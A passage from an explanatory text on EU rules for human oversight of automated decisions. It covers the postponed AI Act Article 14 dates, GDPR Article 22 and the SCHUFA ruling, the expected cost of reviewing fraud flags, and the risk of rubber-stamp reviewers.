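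Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

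- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to ensure that the people overseeing them are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. A program that only looks for fraud in ordinary insurance claims would probably fall outside the list.

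Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the form that took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so organisations should check the text in force.

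A legal duty of this kind rules out having no review, but the organisation can still look for the cheapest arrangement that meets the duty. At r = 30, checking every flag in the running example costs 215 more than checking none. If the same reviewer instead checks a flag only when the claimant asks, and 80% of the wrongly flagged people ask but only 30% of the correctly flagged ones do, review saves 107, because the requests help separate honest claimants from dishonest ones. But people who do not understand the procedure, or fear it, get no review. Such a scheme might also satisfy a right to human intervention without satisfying Article 14, which concerns oversight of the system in use.

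People want some things from review that cannot be included in the calculation, even as a constraint on error rates. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their side and answer for the decision, even if the decision was correct and the hearing changes nothing. An organisation could put a price on this, but enough small savings elsewhere would then outweigh it, and a right is supposed to hold against such savings. The calculation can be used to estimate how much respecting the right adds to the expected cost, but not to show that the right isn't worth respecting.

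The error rates still matter because they can show that a promised review provides no real check. Michigan's agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff, so having a person take part did not guarantee much protection. The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. A reviewer who confirms nearly every flag, right or wrong, is a clear sign of such reliance.
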